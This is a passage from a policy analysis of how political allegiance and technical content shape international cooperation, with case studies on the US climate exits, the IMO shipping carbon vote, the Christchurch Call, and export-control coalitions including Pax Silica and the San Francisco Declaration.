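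Rejoining the Paris Agreement was just as easy. Biden signed the papers on his first day in office, before officials could have worked out a new target. In December 2024, after Trump had won the election, Biden's government submitted a more ambitious pledge that Trump was almost certain to abandon. The pledge may well have been sincere, and it gave states and companies a target, but it was of little use as a forecast of American emissions.

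### What the exits changed

The exits and the disengagement that came with them cost the climate regime money. The United States usually supplied about 22% of the convention's core budget. Michael Bloomberg, who is a United Nations climate envoy, and other philanthropists have promised to cover that gap, which is far easier than replacing the $4 billion.

The missing emissions report matters because the United States is the world's second-largest annual emitter. Robbie Andrew, of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, told Carbon Brief that outsiders can get close to the official carbon dioxide estimates as long as the United States keeps publishing detailed energy data. It is far harder to estimate emissions from agriculture and land use, or emissions of other greenhouse gases.

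Withdrawing the American pledge also changed the projections. The world will warm by 2.6°C this century if countries keep their pledges, according to the United Nations' Emissions Gap Report of October 2026, as described in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026). Harlan put this 0.3°C above a comparable estimate from the year before, while Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) put the increase at about 0.1°C. Both linked the worse outlook to the American withdrawal. These projections assume that governments keep their pledges, so removing one raises the estimate whether or not the government would have kept it. American emissions did diverge from those of the other G20 economies in 2025, but Harlan attributed that to data centres' electricity demand and a cold winter, neither of which resulted from leaving the agreement.

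### Why other governments stayed

Other governments did not follow the United States out of the climate convention. In January 2026 it was the only country that had announced it would leave. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) counted 197 nations at the November summit in Antalya, Turkey, where the United States had no official delegation. Some large American banks did leave a separate climate pact, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, around the time Trump returned to office. A government that wanted to show loyalty to Trump could have left the convention with almost no consequences, yet even Argentina, which joined the Geneva Consensus Declaration in 2026, had not announced an exit. Staying also requires little of a government, so attendance at Antalya is weak evidence of how many will meet their targets.

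Earlier research gave some reason to expect imitation. Campbell, Marrs and colleagues (2019), in *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics*, a team that included the political scientist Skyler Cranmer, studied when states ratified environmental treaties between 1972 and 2000. There were 198 agreements, according to Mershon Center's *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (2019). Their model estimates how much each state's ratifications affect every other state's, and how much joining one treaty affects joining another. Roughly:

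tendency of state A to ratify treaty T = A's own characteristics + (influence of each other state on A × whether that state recently ratified T) + (influence of each other treaty on T × whether A recently ratified that treaty)

Campbell and colleagues reran the model as if the United States had not ratified the framework convention in 1992. Russia's estimated chance of ratifying by 2000 was about 40% without American ratification and 85% with it. American ratification also made Nigeria, Thailand and Uruguay more likely to join, although the United States had no significant direct influence on them. In the model, this happened through indirect influence, in which one state affects a second and the second affects a third. Cranmer concluded that superpowers can influence each other even when they are rivals. A state that follows another into a treaty may therefore not be its ally.

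The model fitted past ratifications much better than a standard one, but Campbell and colleagues say the results are correlations. States may ratify in sequence because they all learn about the same problem. The study is also about joining, so a 45-point rise for Russia when the United States joined doesn't imply a fall of that size when the United States leaves. A state that has already joined must act to leave, and states rarely did so in Davis and Pratt's data.

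The exits might persuade fewer governments than the ratification did for another reason. In 1992 the Senate approved the convention without opposition under a Republican president, so other governments could take American ratification as evidence that informed people in both parties thought the problem serious. They could learn much less from Trump's exits, since they probably expected him to leave whatever the scientists found.

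### The vote on ships' emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, was not on the list of bodies to leave. Its members include both the United States and the governments that most want a price on emissions from ships, which produce around 3% of the world's greenhouse gases. In April 2025 its members approved a Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The framework's technical rules would have required ships to meet two sets of tightening limits on the emissions intensity of their fuel from 2028 to 2035. A ship that missed them would have had to buy "remedial units", priced by how far it fell short, and the money would have gone into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

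Unlike a Paris target, these limits would have been binding, so an opponent had far more reason to fight the framework than to leave the Paris Agreement. The IMO (2025) planned to add the limits to its treaty on pollution from ships, with a further vote in October to adopt them. The four American secretaries argued in August that the framework would raise prices for consumers, depend on expensive fuels that were not available at scale, rule out fuels in which American industry leads, and help China.

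Some of these objections to the text were reasonable. In Singapore in September 2025, sustainable methanol cost almost four times as much as ordinary low-sulphur fuel for the same energy, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). But American industry was divided. The Renewable Fuels Association, a large biofuel group, backed the framework because it could create a big market for American producers.

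The administration also threatened governments that disagreed. The August statement warned IMO members that the United States would look for their support and would "not hesitate to retaliate". The State Department told Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, that it was preparing remedies including tariffs, visa restrictions and port levies. Nine diplomats described blunter threats to Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. American officials told an Asian ambassador that the country's sailors would be unable to go ashore in American ports, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio phoned officials in several countries to threaten penalties. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accounts from Europeans. The administration denied making personal threats,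 but its energy secretary, Chris Wright, said publicly that he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries.

The secretaries also described the framework as a "European-led neocolonial export of global climate regulations". This invited governments to treat the vote as a choice between Europe and the United States, and a delegate who only wanted to discuss fuel limits would have found that choice hard to avoid.

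On 17 October 2025, a Saudi motion to adjourn the decision for a year passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, India and Panama had supported the framework in April but now voted for delay. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea had also supported it but now abstained, as partly reported in Marine Link's *UN Shipping Agency Votes to Postpone Carbon Price Decision for a Year* (2025). Argentina went from abstaining to opposing the deal, according to Terra Daily. If four governments had voted no instead of yes, the motion would have failed in a 53–53 tie, so the American pressure may well have been decisive.

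Even so, a vote for delay isn't good evidence of friendship with Washington. China had publicly supported adoption that week and was still backing the framework a year later. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) gives a procedural reason for caution. States with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a vote by objecting in writing, so a narrow win might not have lasted. Economic interests may explain other states' positions, since Greece and Cyprus own many ships and Saudi Arabia sells oil. A small Caribbean state that gave in to a threat was acting out of fear. Votes against delay are easier to interpret because the threats made them risky. Some Pacific island states that had abstained in April, thinking the framework too weak, now supported it openly despite that risk, which looks like a sign of conviction.

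### From a framework to an outline

E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* reported that the administration then tried to end the framework altogether. The framework nevertheless came through another round of talks largely intact in September 2026, according to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. By the end of November, several delegations were arguing that the pollution treaty's rules on air emissions did not allow mandatory payments, an objection that Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) counted among the new obstacles to adoption. The United States had by then proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead of a mandatory price. A government that offers an alternative is objecting at least partly to the content, though a voluntary scheme would also leave little to enforce.

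The committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not hold the postponed vote. Members agreed instead on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) noted that most countries supported the core design and that a handful had blocked it. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reported that the rules would now enter into force in 2029, two years late, and that ships would have to comply from 2030.

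Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes several ways in which the outline is weaker than the framework. The outline replaces the two sets of limits with a single set that later splits in two, but it gives neither the date of the split nor the new limits. It also allows a company whose ship misses its target to invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. That idea came from a group that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the original framework is technically still available, but its adoption in that form looks increasingly unlikely.

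Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to force a vote. He said a divided result could have made it harder to write guidelines and set up verification and certification afterwards. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, was disappointed but saw cooperation between governments returning, according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Tonga worried that delegates were merely postponing the main arguments until the next session.

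### Money and targets suffered more than the technical work

Political signalling did the most damage where governments had to agree on something new or pay for it, as with climate finance and the price on ships' emissions. It wasn't the only cause, since oil producers would have opposed the shipping framework anyway. Routine technical work was less affected. The IMO's working group on greenhouse gases met the week after the adjournment and continued writing guidelines for the framework, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships. On the day the committee's meeting ended in December 2026, the IMO published its data for 2025, when the average carbon intensity of shipping was 33.1% lower than in 2008 and biofuels made up 1.2% of reported fuel. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules still bind the remaining members, although the American figures are missing.

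Guidelines are of limited use until governments adopt the rules they explain. Before the 2025 adjournment, Brazil's delegate warned that a delay would amount to rejection because so much of the text might need redrafting. Members have now reopened the limits, so the working group may have to rewrite some of its guidelines too.

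## What does the Christchurch Call show?

The Christchurch Call, a 2019 pledge against terrorist and violent extremist content online, committed governments to much less than a price on ships' emissions would have. Internet companies had to do most of the work, and most of those that signed were American. The US government refused to join in 2019 and joined in 2021, but the American companies took part throughout. The case is therefore a rough test of how much a government's signature matters to technical work.

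### The attack and the text

On 15 March 2019 a white nationalist shot and killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the first 17 minutes live on Facebook. *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* (Bromell, 2021) reports that the video stayed up for nearly an hour, until the police alerted Facebook, whose software had not recognised it. It had about 4,000 views by then, but copies were spreading. Facebook removed 1.5 million of them in the next 24 hours, 1.2 million of which it blocked at upload. More than a month later, people were still finding re-edited versions with altered digital identifiers.

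New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris on 15 May 2019. Eighteen governments and eight companies signed, including Facebook, Google and Twitter. Governments promise to address the causes of extremism, enforce existing laws against extremist content, encourage responsible reporting by the media, and consider further action, possibly including regulation. Companies promise to prevent uploads, remove what gets through, reduce the risks of livestreaming, review algorithms that may steer users towards extremist material, and publish regular figures on what they remove. Both groups promise to develop a rapid joint response to attacks.

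The companies' commitments are more technical, notably the one to publish regular figures on removals. But the Call sets no thresholds or deadlines and does not define terrorist or violent extremist content.

### Was it the same text as in 2017?

The White House backed the Call's overall goals but said it was "not currently in a position to join the endorsement", according to ARY News' *White House says not signing 'Christchurch call' against online extremism*. Officials cited constitutional concerns but did not name a clause. The First Amendment lets the US government punish extremist speech only in narrow cases, such as incitement to imminent violence. The White House's science and technology office argued that "the best tool to defeat terrorist speech is productive speech", according to The Hill's *White House won’t endorse global call to fight online extremism*.

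The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, did not believe this explanation. DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* said that the same administration had joined a G7 statement in May 2017 with "virtually identical" policies. It argued that the only apparent difference was that the terrorists were Islamic State militants in 2017 and white nationalists in 2019. If the texts did match, this would be a strong result on the test of whether a government accepts the same content from a different sponsor.

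G7 leaders issued their statement in Taormina, Italy, days after the Manchester bombing. Nearly everything in it about the internet is in one of its fifteen paragraphs.

| Subject | G7 statement, 2017 | Christchurch Call, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing content | Governments call on companies to do substantially more | Companies promise to prevent uploads and remove content immediately and permanently |
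| Detection tools | Governments promise to support industry's work, including a planned industry forum | Governments and companies promise to speed up research; companies promise to coordinate, for instance by investing in the forum |
| Counter-messaging | Governments promise to support it | Governments and companies promise to support it |
| Livestreams, algorithms, public figures on removals | Nothing | Companies promise action on all three |
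| Joint response to attacks | Nothing specific to online content | Governments and companies promise to develop one |
| Laws against extremist content | Nothing | Governments promise to enforce those that apply |
| News reporting | Nothing | Governments promise to encourage ethical standards |
| New regulation | Nothing | Governments promise to consider it, among other options |

DFRLab was right about the goals and the first three rows, but "virtually identical" is wrong on the point in dispute. The last three rows concern what governments do about speech. The G7 statement has no equivalent of these clauses, which are also the ones most likely to worry a First Amendment lawyer.

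This considerably weakens the inference that the government acted out of allegiance. The earlier illustration gave a government that judges texts on their merits a 10% chance of accepting one text and refusing a nearly identical one. Here the later text adds the kind of clause the government complained about, so 40% seems fairer. If a government acting out of allegiance still has a 60% chance of making the same choices, an onlooker who was 50% confident of allegiance should become 60% confident, not 86%.

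### The legal case for refusing

A cautious White House lawyer had several reasons to advise against signing. The promise to enforce "applicable laws" is harmless to a country with few such laws, but the clause on regulation requires any measures to be consistent with international human rights law, which protects less speech than the American constitution does. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for instance, obliges states to ban incitement to hatred. When the United States ratified it in 1992, it entered a reservation to that obligation to protect free speech, so the worry long predated the Trump administration.

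Some critics of the Trump administration's failure to join overstated how harmless the text was. The Center for American Progress' *CAP’s Simon Clark on the Trump Administration’s Failure to Join* states that nothing in the Call "even insinuates" that governments should regulate speech. The clause on regulation does suggest this, although governments promise only to consider it. Bromell, a New Zealand policy scholar, thought governments should act but concluded that "eliminating" terrorist and violent extremist content, the aim in the Call's title, was impossible without draconian censorship.

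The conduct test also gives the refusal some support. When the United States eventually joined, the New Zealand prime minister's office said the country had been a "constructive, engaged partner" on many of the Call's issues since the launch (*PM Spokesperson Comment On US Joining The Christchurch Call*, Scoop). A host will naturally be polite to a new member, but a government that had refused mainly to snub Ardern and Macron would have had little reason to help them.

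There was also a political motive. Hours after the refusal, the White House began collecting complaints of political bias and censorship by Facebook, Google and Twitter. DFRLab linked this to Facebook's ban on white nationalist content, which followed the Christchurch attack and which Trump had criticised. Praising the same companies in Paris for removing more content would have been awkward. (Trump may of course have sincerely believed that the companies removed too much.)

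The biggest weakness in the legal case is that the United States could easily have signed and announced that it would do nothing contrary to the First Amendment. Two months may have been too short for lawyers to agree on such a statement, but the administration had another twenty months in office and still did not join. Its legal doubts were probably real, but they explain a delay better than a lasting refusal.

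### Joining with the same objection

Joe Biden's government joined the Christchurch Call on 7 May 2021. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) promised not to violate the First Amendment or reasonable expectations of privacy. According to HSToday, the State Department said that the American position "remains unchanged" and that its preferred answer to terrorist speech was more speech. The Trump administration had said almost the same thing in 2019.

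The Biden administration had different priorities, and its State Department called countering domestic violent extremism, including the racially motivated kind, "a compelling priority". DFRLab had blamed the 2019 refusal on a lack of concern about white nationalist violence. The new emphasis fits that reading, though an administration has reason to present itself as better than its predecessor. The Biden administration also valued working with allies, and joining put it in a better position to object if other governments used the Call to justify censorship, which the State Department said it would watch for.

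The two administrations therefore agreed about the law but disagreed about whether to sign anyway. With the Geneva Consensus Declaration, by contrast, each side rejected the other's beliefs.

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his government does not appear to have announced that it is leaving the Call. The January 2026 order to leave 66 international bodies, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), omits the Call. The order does list the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, and the Global Counterterrorism Forum, which the Call's signatories had named as one of the efforts already under way. It also lists a voluntary compact on carbon-free energy, so the Call's lack of legal force would not have kept it off. Officials may have overlooked the Call or not thought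 it worth an announcement, and the order left the review of international bodies open.

American policy has moved away from the Call. The Justice Department settled a lawsuit alleging that Biden's State Department had promoted technologies that platforms could use to suppress Americans' speech, and it presented the settlement as carrying out Trump's order against federal censorship. The Call commits governments to helping develop tools that detect and remove content, which is at least close to what the plaintiffs complained about. Observers can learn very little from a signature that a government has left in place.

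### The Paris Call of 2018

The United States had a similar history with the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which Macron launched in November 2018. (It is separate from the Paris Call on AI of November 2026.) Its supporters endorse nine principles, such as protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks and preventing the theft of trade secrets. Microsoft, Google and Facebook signed, but the Trump administration did not join, and neither did Russia or China. The Biden administration joined in November 2021.

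Free speech is a poor explanation for that refusal, since the principles are mostly about hacking. The two refusals together suggest that the Trump administration disliked this kind of declaration, or perhaps its French sponsor, regardless of the content. But a government with powerful hacking units also had reasons to avoid promising restraint in cyberspace. The refusals also came from the same administration within six months, so they are not independent evidence.

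### The technical work went on without Washington

Most of the technical work ran through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in July 2017. In September 2019, in response to the attack and the Call, its members agreed to turn it into an independent body with its own executive director and an advisory committee that included governments and civil society.

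Its main tool is a shared database of digital fingerprints, called hashes. When a company finds a terrorist video, it computes a number from the file and adds that number to the database. Other companies compute hashes for files on their own services, look for matches, and decide under their own rules whether to remove the matching files. They don't have to share the video or any user data. The method works only on known material, and someone who edits a video enough can avoid a match, which is why the altered copies of the Christchurch video were such a problem.

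Members also had to agree on what counted as terrorist material. Bromell reports that they limited the database to groups on the United Nations sanctions list and to material from attacks for which the forum had declared an incident. A video by a lone attacker with no listed group behind him therefore qualifies only if the forum has declared an incident. By July 2020, the Christchurch attacker's material made up 6.8% of the database, and material from a 2019 shooting in Halle, Germany, made up another 2%. The database held more than 300,000 hashes by early 2021. A separate programme, begun two months before the Christchurch attack, had let companies alert each other to about 24,000 links.

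Crisis protocols cover the first hours after an attack, when no hash, or digital fingerprint, of the attacker's video exists yet. Companies and governments agree in advance whom to contact, how to declare an incident and how to circulate hashes of the video as soon as someone has it. The Halle shooting in October 2019 was the first real test. Twitch, where the attacker had streamed, removed the video, but edited versions kept appearing on Telegram, an encrypted messaging service. MFAT's *Christchurch Call*, a page from New Zealand's foreign ministry, reports three crisis protocols in operation that did not exist at the time of the Christchurch attack.

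This work has continued. GIFCT (2026) reported in November that it had 44 member companies, that Meta, Facebook's owner, chaired its board, and that members had activated its incident response system a record number of times that year. Activations may have risen because there were more attacks, more members or a greater readiness to use the system, so the record doesn't show that fewer people now see such videos.

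Research on recommendation algorithms has advanced more slowly. Companies have commercial reasons to keep the algorithms secret, and the Call protects trade secrets. In 2022 the United States and New Zealand announced a project with Twitter and Microsoft to build software that would let outsiders study the algorithms without seeing users' private data. This project is the clearest case in which American membership may have added something to the Call. New Zealand and France have since handed the Call to a foundation, which still planned to build tools to study how algorithms affect radicalisation (Carnegie Corporation, *The Christchurch Call Foundation*, 2024).

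The American absence from 2019 to 2021 made little visible difference to the rest of the effort. The forum's reform, the early crisis protocols and much of the database's growth all date from those two years. Other governments kept joining, and MFAT's *Christchurch Call second anniversary* put the total at 55 in May 2021. Seven of the eight companies that signed in Paris had their headquarters in the United States, so the regime had the firms it most needed from the start. The Call's own contribution is harder to judge, because the forum and the database predate it and DFRLab acknowledged that many of the promised initiatives were already under way.

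The companies could also take part without defying their government. The White House had said in 2019 that the private sector should regulate its own content, and no official threatened a company for signing, whereas American officials threatened governments over the shipping vote. If an administration came to treat sharing fingerprints as censorship, the companies' signatures would do much less to protect that work.

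## What do export-control coalitions show?

The members of an export-control coalition want to keep certain goods away from certain countries, so a government that joins is taking a side. Climate change and terrorist videos are different, because all governments could in principle tackle them together. Calling an export-control coalition political is therefore a weak criticism. A critic would have to show that the members do nothing except take sides, or that taking sides has made them worse at controlling exports.

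The work is technical. Members agree on a list of goods, software and know-how, usually with thresholds, such as how precisely a machine tool must cut to be covered. Each government then writes the list into its own law and makes exporters apply for a licence to sell anything on it. The regimes are voluntary for governments, since nobody can punish one for leaving an item off, but a company that ships a listed item without a licence may be prosecuted at home.

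An export-control list achieves little unless the coalition's members make most of the goods on it. Suppose the target country normally buys 20% of the world's supply of some machine. If members make 65% of the supply, the target can buy everything it needs from the outsiders who make the other 35%. If members make 95%, outsiders make only 5%, so the target can get at most a quarter of what it wants until somebody builds new factories. Goods that few countries can make are known as chokepoints. The chip supply chain has more than 50 points at which a single region controls over 65% of the world market, according to *Pax Silica*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank.

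Members must also trust each other, because one lax customs service can let the target obtain goods that the other members are withholding. This gives a coalition a practical reason to prefer friendly countries, which may help explain why Davis and Pratt found that alliances predicted membership most strongly in security organisations.

### CoCom and Wassenaar

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in 1950 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It was not based on a treaty. Members kept three lists, covering arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. Any member could generally veto another's request for an exception to sell a listed item.

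By the end, CoCom had 17 members: all the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Membership followed alliances more closely than technical capability. Sweden and Switzerland made advanced machinery but were neutral and stayed out, though they cooperated informally. Greece, Portugal and Turkey belonged despite making little technology that the Soviet Union wanted.

Loyal allies still disagreed about the export-control lists. In 1957 Britain abandoned the extra restrictions on China because it wanted the trade. In the 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg misdescribed computer-controlled milling equipment to the authorities and sold it to the Soviet Union, which used it to make submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines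 arrived. The affair is better evidence of uneven enforcement than of useless lists, since the Soviet Union is unlikely to have gone to such trouble for machines it could buy openly.

CoCom closed in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had Russia as a founding member, replaced it in 1996. Its 42 members maintain one list of arms and another of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They exchange information about sales and refusals, but each decides on its own licences and none can veto another's exports. But changes to the lists require consensus, so any member can block them.

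After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its veto became a serious obstacle to updating the Wassenaar dual-use list. The old entries kept working because members had already written them into their own laws, but the list lacked entries for newer technology. Spain, France, Britain, Canada and the United States got around the veto in 2023 and 2024 by adding similar controls on quantum computers to their national lists, and in 2025 the European Union put items that Wassenaar had failed to adopt into its common list. The veto delayed new controls and deprived members of a shared procedure. Delay matters more for AI chips than for machine tools, since a threshold set for one generation of chips may be out of date by the next.

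### Controls without Russia

The invasion also produced a new coalition, in which the United States, the 27 members of the European Union and 11 other governments restricted sales to Russia of chips, computers, sensors and other goods useful in war. Washington required US licences for some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, but exempted countries with similar controls. The first list of exempt countries left out South Korea, which announced controls within days and soon got an exemption. Whatever its view of the war, South Korea had a good reason to join, because its companies could then apply to Seoul instead of Washington for licences.

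A country's role in producing the listed goods doesn't fully explain who joined. Iceland and Liechtenstein joined although they make very few of them. Malaysia, which packages and tests a large share of the world's chips, stayed out, and so did Turkey, a NATO ally. Switzerland joined despite its neutrality.

Western chips continued to turn up in Russian missiles and drones, many by way of China, Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. Russia had to pay more for them but could still get them, because middlemen can easily resell ordinary commercial chips. A coalition has a better chance of controlling machines that weigh many tonnes and need the maker's engineers to keep them running.

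The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and some other chip-making machinery. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, but Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell much of what American companies could not. After talks with Washington, Japan added 23 types of chip-making equipment to its control list from July 2023. The Netherlands began to require licences for its more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines that September, though neither government named China as the target.

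This was the smallest of the coalitions, and it operated without a public declaration. The Dutch put sales by their most valuable company at risk, which makes the controls a costly signal, but it is less certain what they signalled. The Elcano Royal Institute describes Washington's pressure on its partners, so the Dutch may have been satisfying an ally, protecting their own security or both. Chinese customers would have faced the same licence requirement whatever the motive.

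Export controls have had mixed results. Chinese companies bought ASML machines in large numbers before the rules took full effect, and in 2023 China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, produced an advanced processor for Huawei with older equipment. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the United States wanted a lead of four to five years over China when Joe Biden took office, and the lead is now roughly six to 18 months. That doesn't prove the controls failed, because nobody knows how long the lead would have been without them.

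### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 as a partnership on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. After its second summit, in June 2026, the group included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs it, has presented it as a coalition with a shared purpose, but its founding text has almost no technical content.

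Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* recognise the importance of supply chains, encourage joint projects and intend to cooperate on security. They "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but they accept no control list, deadline or reporting duty. The European Commission has confirmed that the text is not legally binding, according to Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

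The declaration exists in at least two versions. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed one at the launch as the complete text, and the Lithuanian government's website has another.

| Subject | Text in NE Global | Copy on the Lithuanian site |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies to reduce | "Coercive" ones | "Excessive" ones |
| Overcapacity that distorts markets | "State-backed" | No mention of the state |
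| Whose access to technology to prevent | "Countries or entities of concern" | Nobody in particular |
| Information networks to build | "Only" trusted ones, free from control by countries of concern | Trusted ones |
| President Trump | A paragraph recalling his call for a new economic diplomacy | Nothing |

Each of these differences makes the Lithuanian copy either less pointed about China or less flattering to the sponsor. It is unclear which governments signed which version, though Lokmat Times, an Indian newspaper, quoted the softer wording as the declaration's text. A government that wanted American technology without a quarrel with Beijing would have had good reason to prefer the softer version. If that version came later, the dilution was odd, because the declaration had no technical content to weaken and the drafters removed only some of the wording that signalled allegiance.

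At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A government that only wanted a safer supply of chips therefore had partners taking a position on AI regulation, a different political question.

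The newest text is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relying on the Financial Times, described a pact among nine governments. The State Department counted ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The difference appears to be Singapore, which is missing from the list in InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same Financial Times report.

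Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the ten countries agreed to work together to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer could give a hostile country a military advantage or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of their national policies and propose five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

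The State Department says the declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The baseline is very broad, with a category covering software, raw materials and know-how, so customs officers could not use it to decide which shipments to inspect. The Chinese report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that the signatories have not yet agreed on a common control list or binding joint limits on exports to China.

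| Coalition | Common control list | Force in national law | What one member can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | Yes | Yes | Another member's exception for a listed item |
| Wassenaar, from 1996 | Yes | Yes | A change to the lists |
| Coalition against Russia, from 2022 | Broadly similar national lists | Yes | Nothing |
| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls, from 2023 | No, each wrote its own | Yes | Nothing |
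| Pax Silica, from 2025 | No | No | Nothing |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | No, two broad categories | No | Nothing |

American funding may eventually supply some of the missing content. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. In August it invited bids for a system to verify cargo using cryptography, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available. An outsider could check whether such a system worked. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million the government had committed, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract.

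### Chokepoints or friends?

Before most of the current members had joined, the Elcano Royal Institute argued that the United States had chosen its partners for what they controlled. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea has memory chips, and Japan has materials and machinery. The institute said India, Malaysia, Vietnam and others were absent because they lacked advanced capabilities in any critical stage of production.

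India then signed in February 2026, two months after the launch, which was too soon for it to have built an advanced chip industry. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that India had a more practical reason to join. A Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, would have limited India's purchases of advanced AI chips, whereas Pax Silica offers the prospect of access to American technology and has so far attached no licensing requirements. American officials had grown worried about India's dependence on Chinese technology. Both governments could therefore have wanted India to sign even if they did not feel especially close to each other.

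Other members are easier to classify. Kazakhstan is a military ally of Russia with plenty of minerals, so its minerals explain its membership better than political closeness to Washington does. El Salvador and Paraguay make none of the chokepoint goods, but their governments are on good terms with Trump's. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and takes part, but it has not signed the founding declaration, presumably because China claims the island and many governments avoid signing documents alongside Taiwan.

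Canada's omission is stranger, because it is a NATO ally with large mineral reserves. It attended the launch as a guest but has not signed, and Bean lists its absence, along with Mexico's, among the criticisms of the group. Neither explanation fits unless political closeness means the current relationship between two leaders rather than an alliance. If it does, membership may change with elections, as American membership of the Paris Agreement has.

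Technical weight can also be defined too loosely to test. The Elcano Royal Institute credits Singapore with finance and logistics, Israel with venture capital and the United Arab Emirates with sovereign wealth funds. These are useful, but if money, minerals and ports all count as technical weight, almost any country qualifies. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands met a stricter standard when they controlled equipment exports, because together they had most of the advanced tools that China needed.

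The Netherlands was not among the original signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, so they could not make commitments on ASML's behalf. InternetUA reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later. According to 凤凰网, some European governments feared that Washington's rules were too broad and would limit their freedom to make their own technology policy. That worry concerns the content of the rules, but France's objections go further. Tao cites a Euronews report in which France described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

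### Is security a label for commercial rivalry?

China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration on 16 November by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to closed, exclusive groups and ideological dividing lines. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). Ding Chun, a specialist on Europe at Fudan University, told Tao that the EU might have to buy more American technology and might lose industrial competitiveness.

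China has an obvious interest in this argument, and it also restricts exports. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, its 2023 controls on gallium and germanium showed that it could use its dominance of raw materials as leverage. The institute puts China's share of rare-earth refining at almost 90%. Governments therefore have a security reason to seek other suppliers, whether or not they trust Washington.

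American officials have nevertheless supplied some of the best evidence for the Chinese complaint. The State Department said that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. But Helberg, speaking at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, described winning the AI race as a matter of innovation, secure supply chains and market share, and wanted American-led systems to become "the global default". Market share is a commercial aim, but that doesn't make the security aim false, and Helberg presented the two as parts of the same contest.

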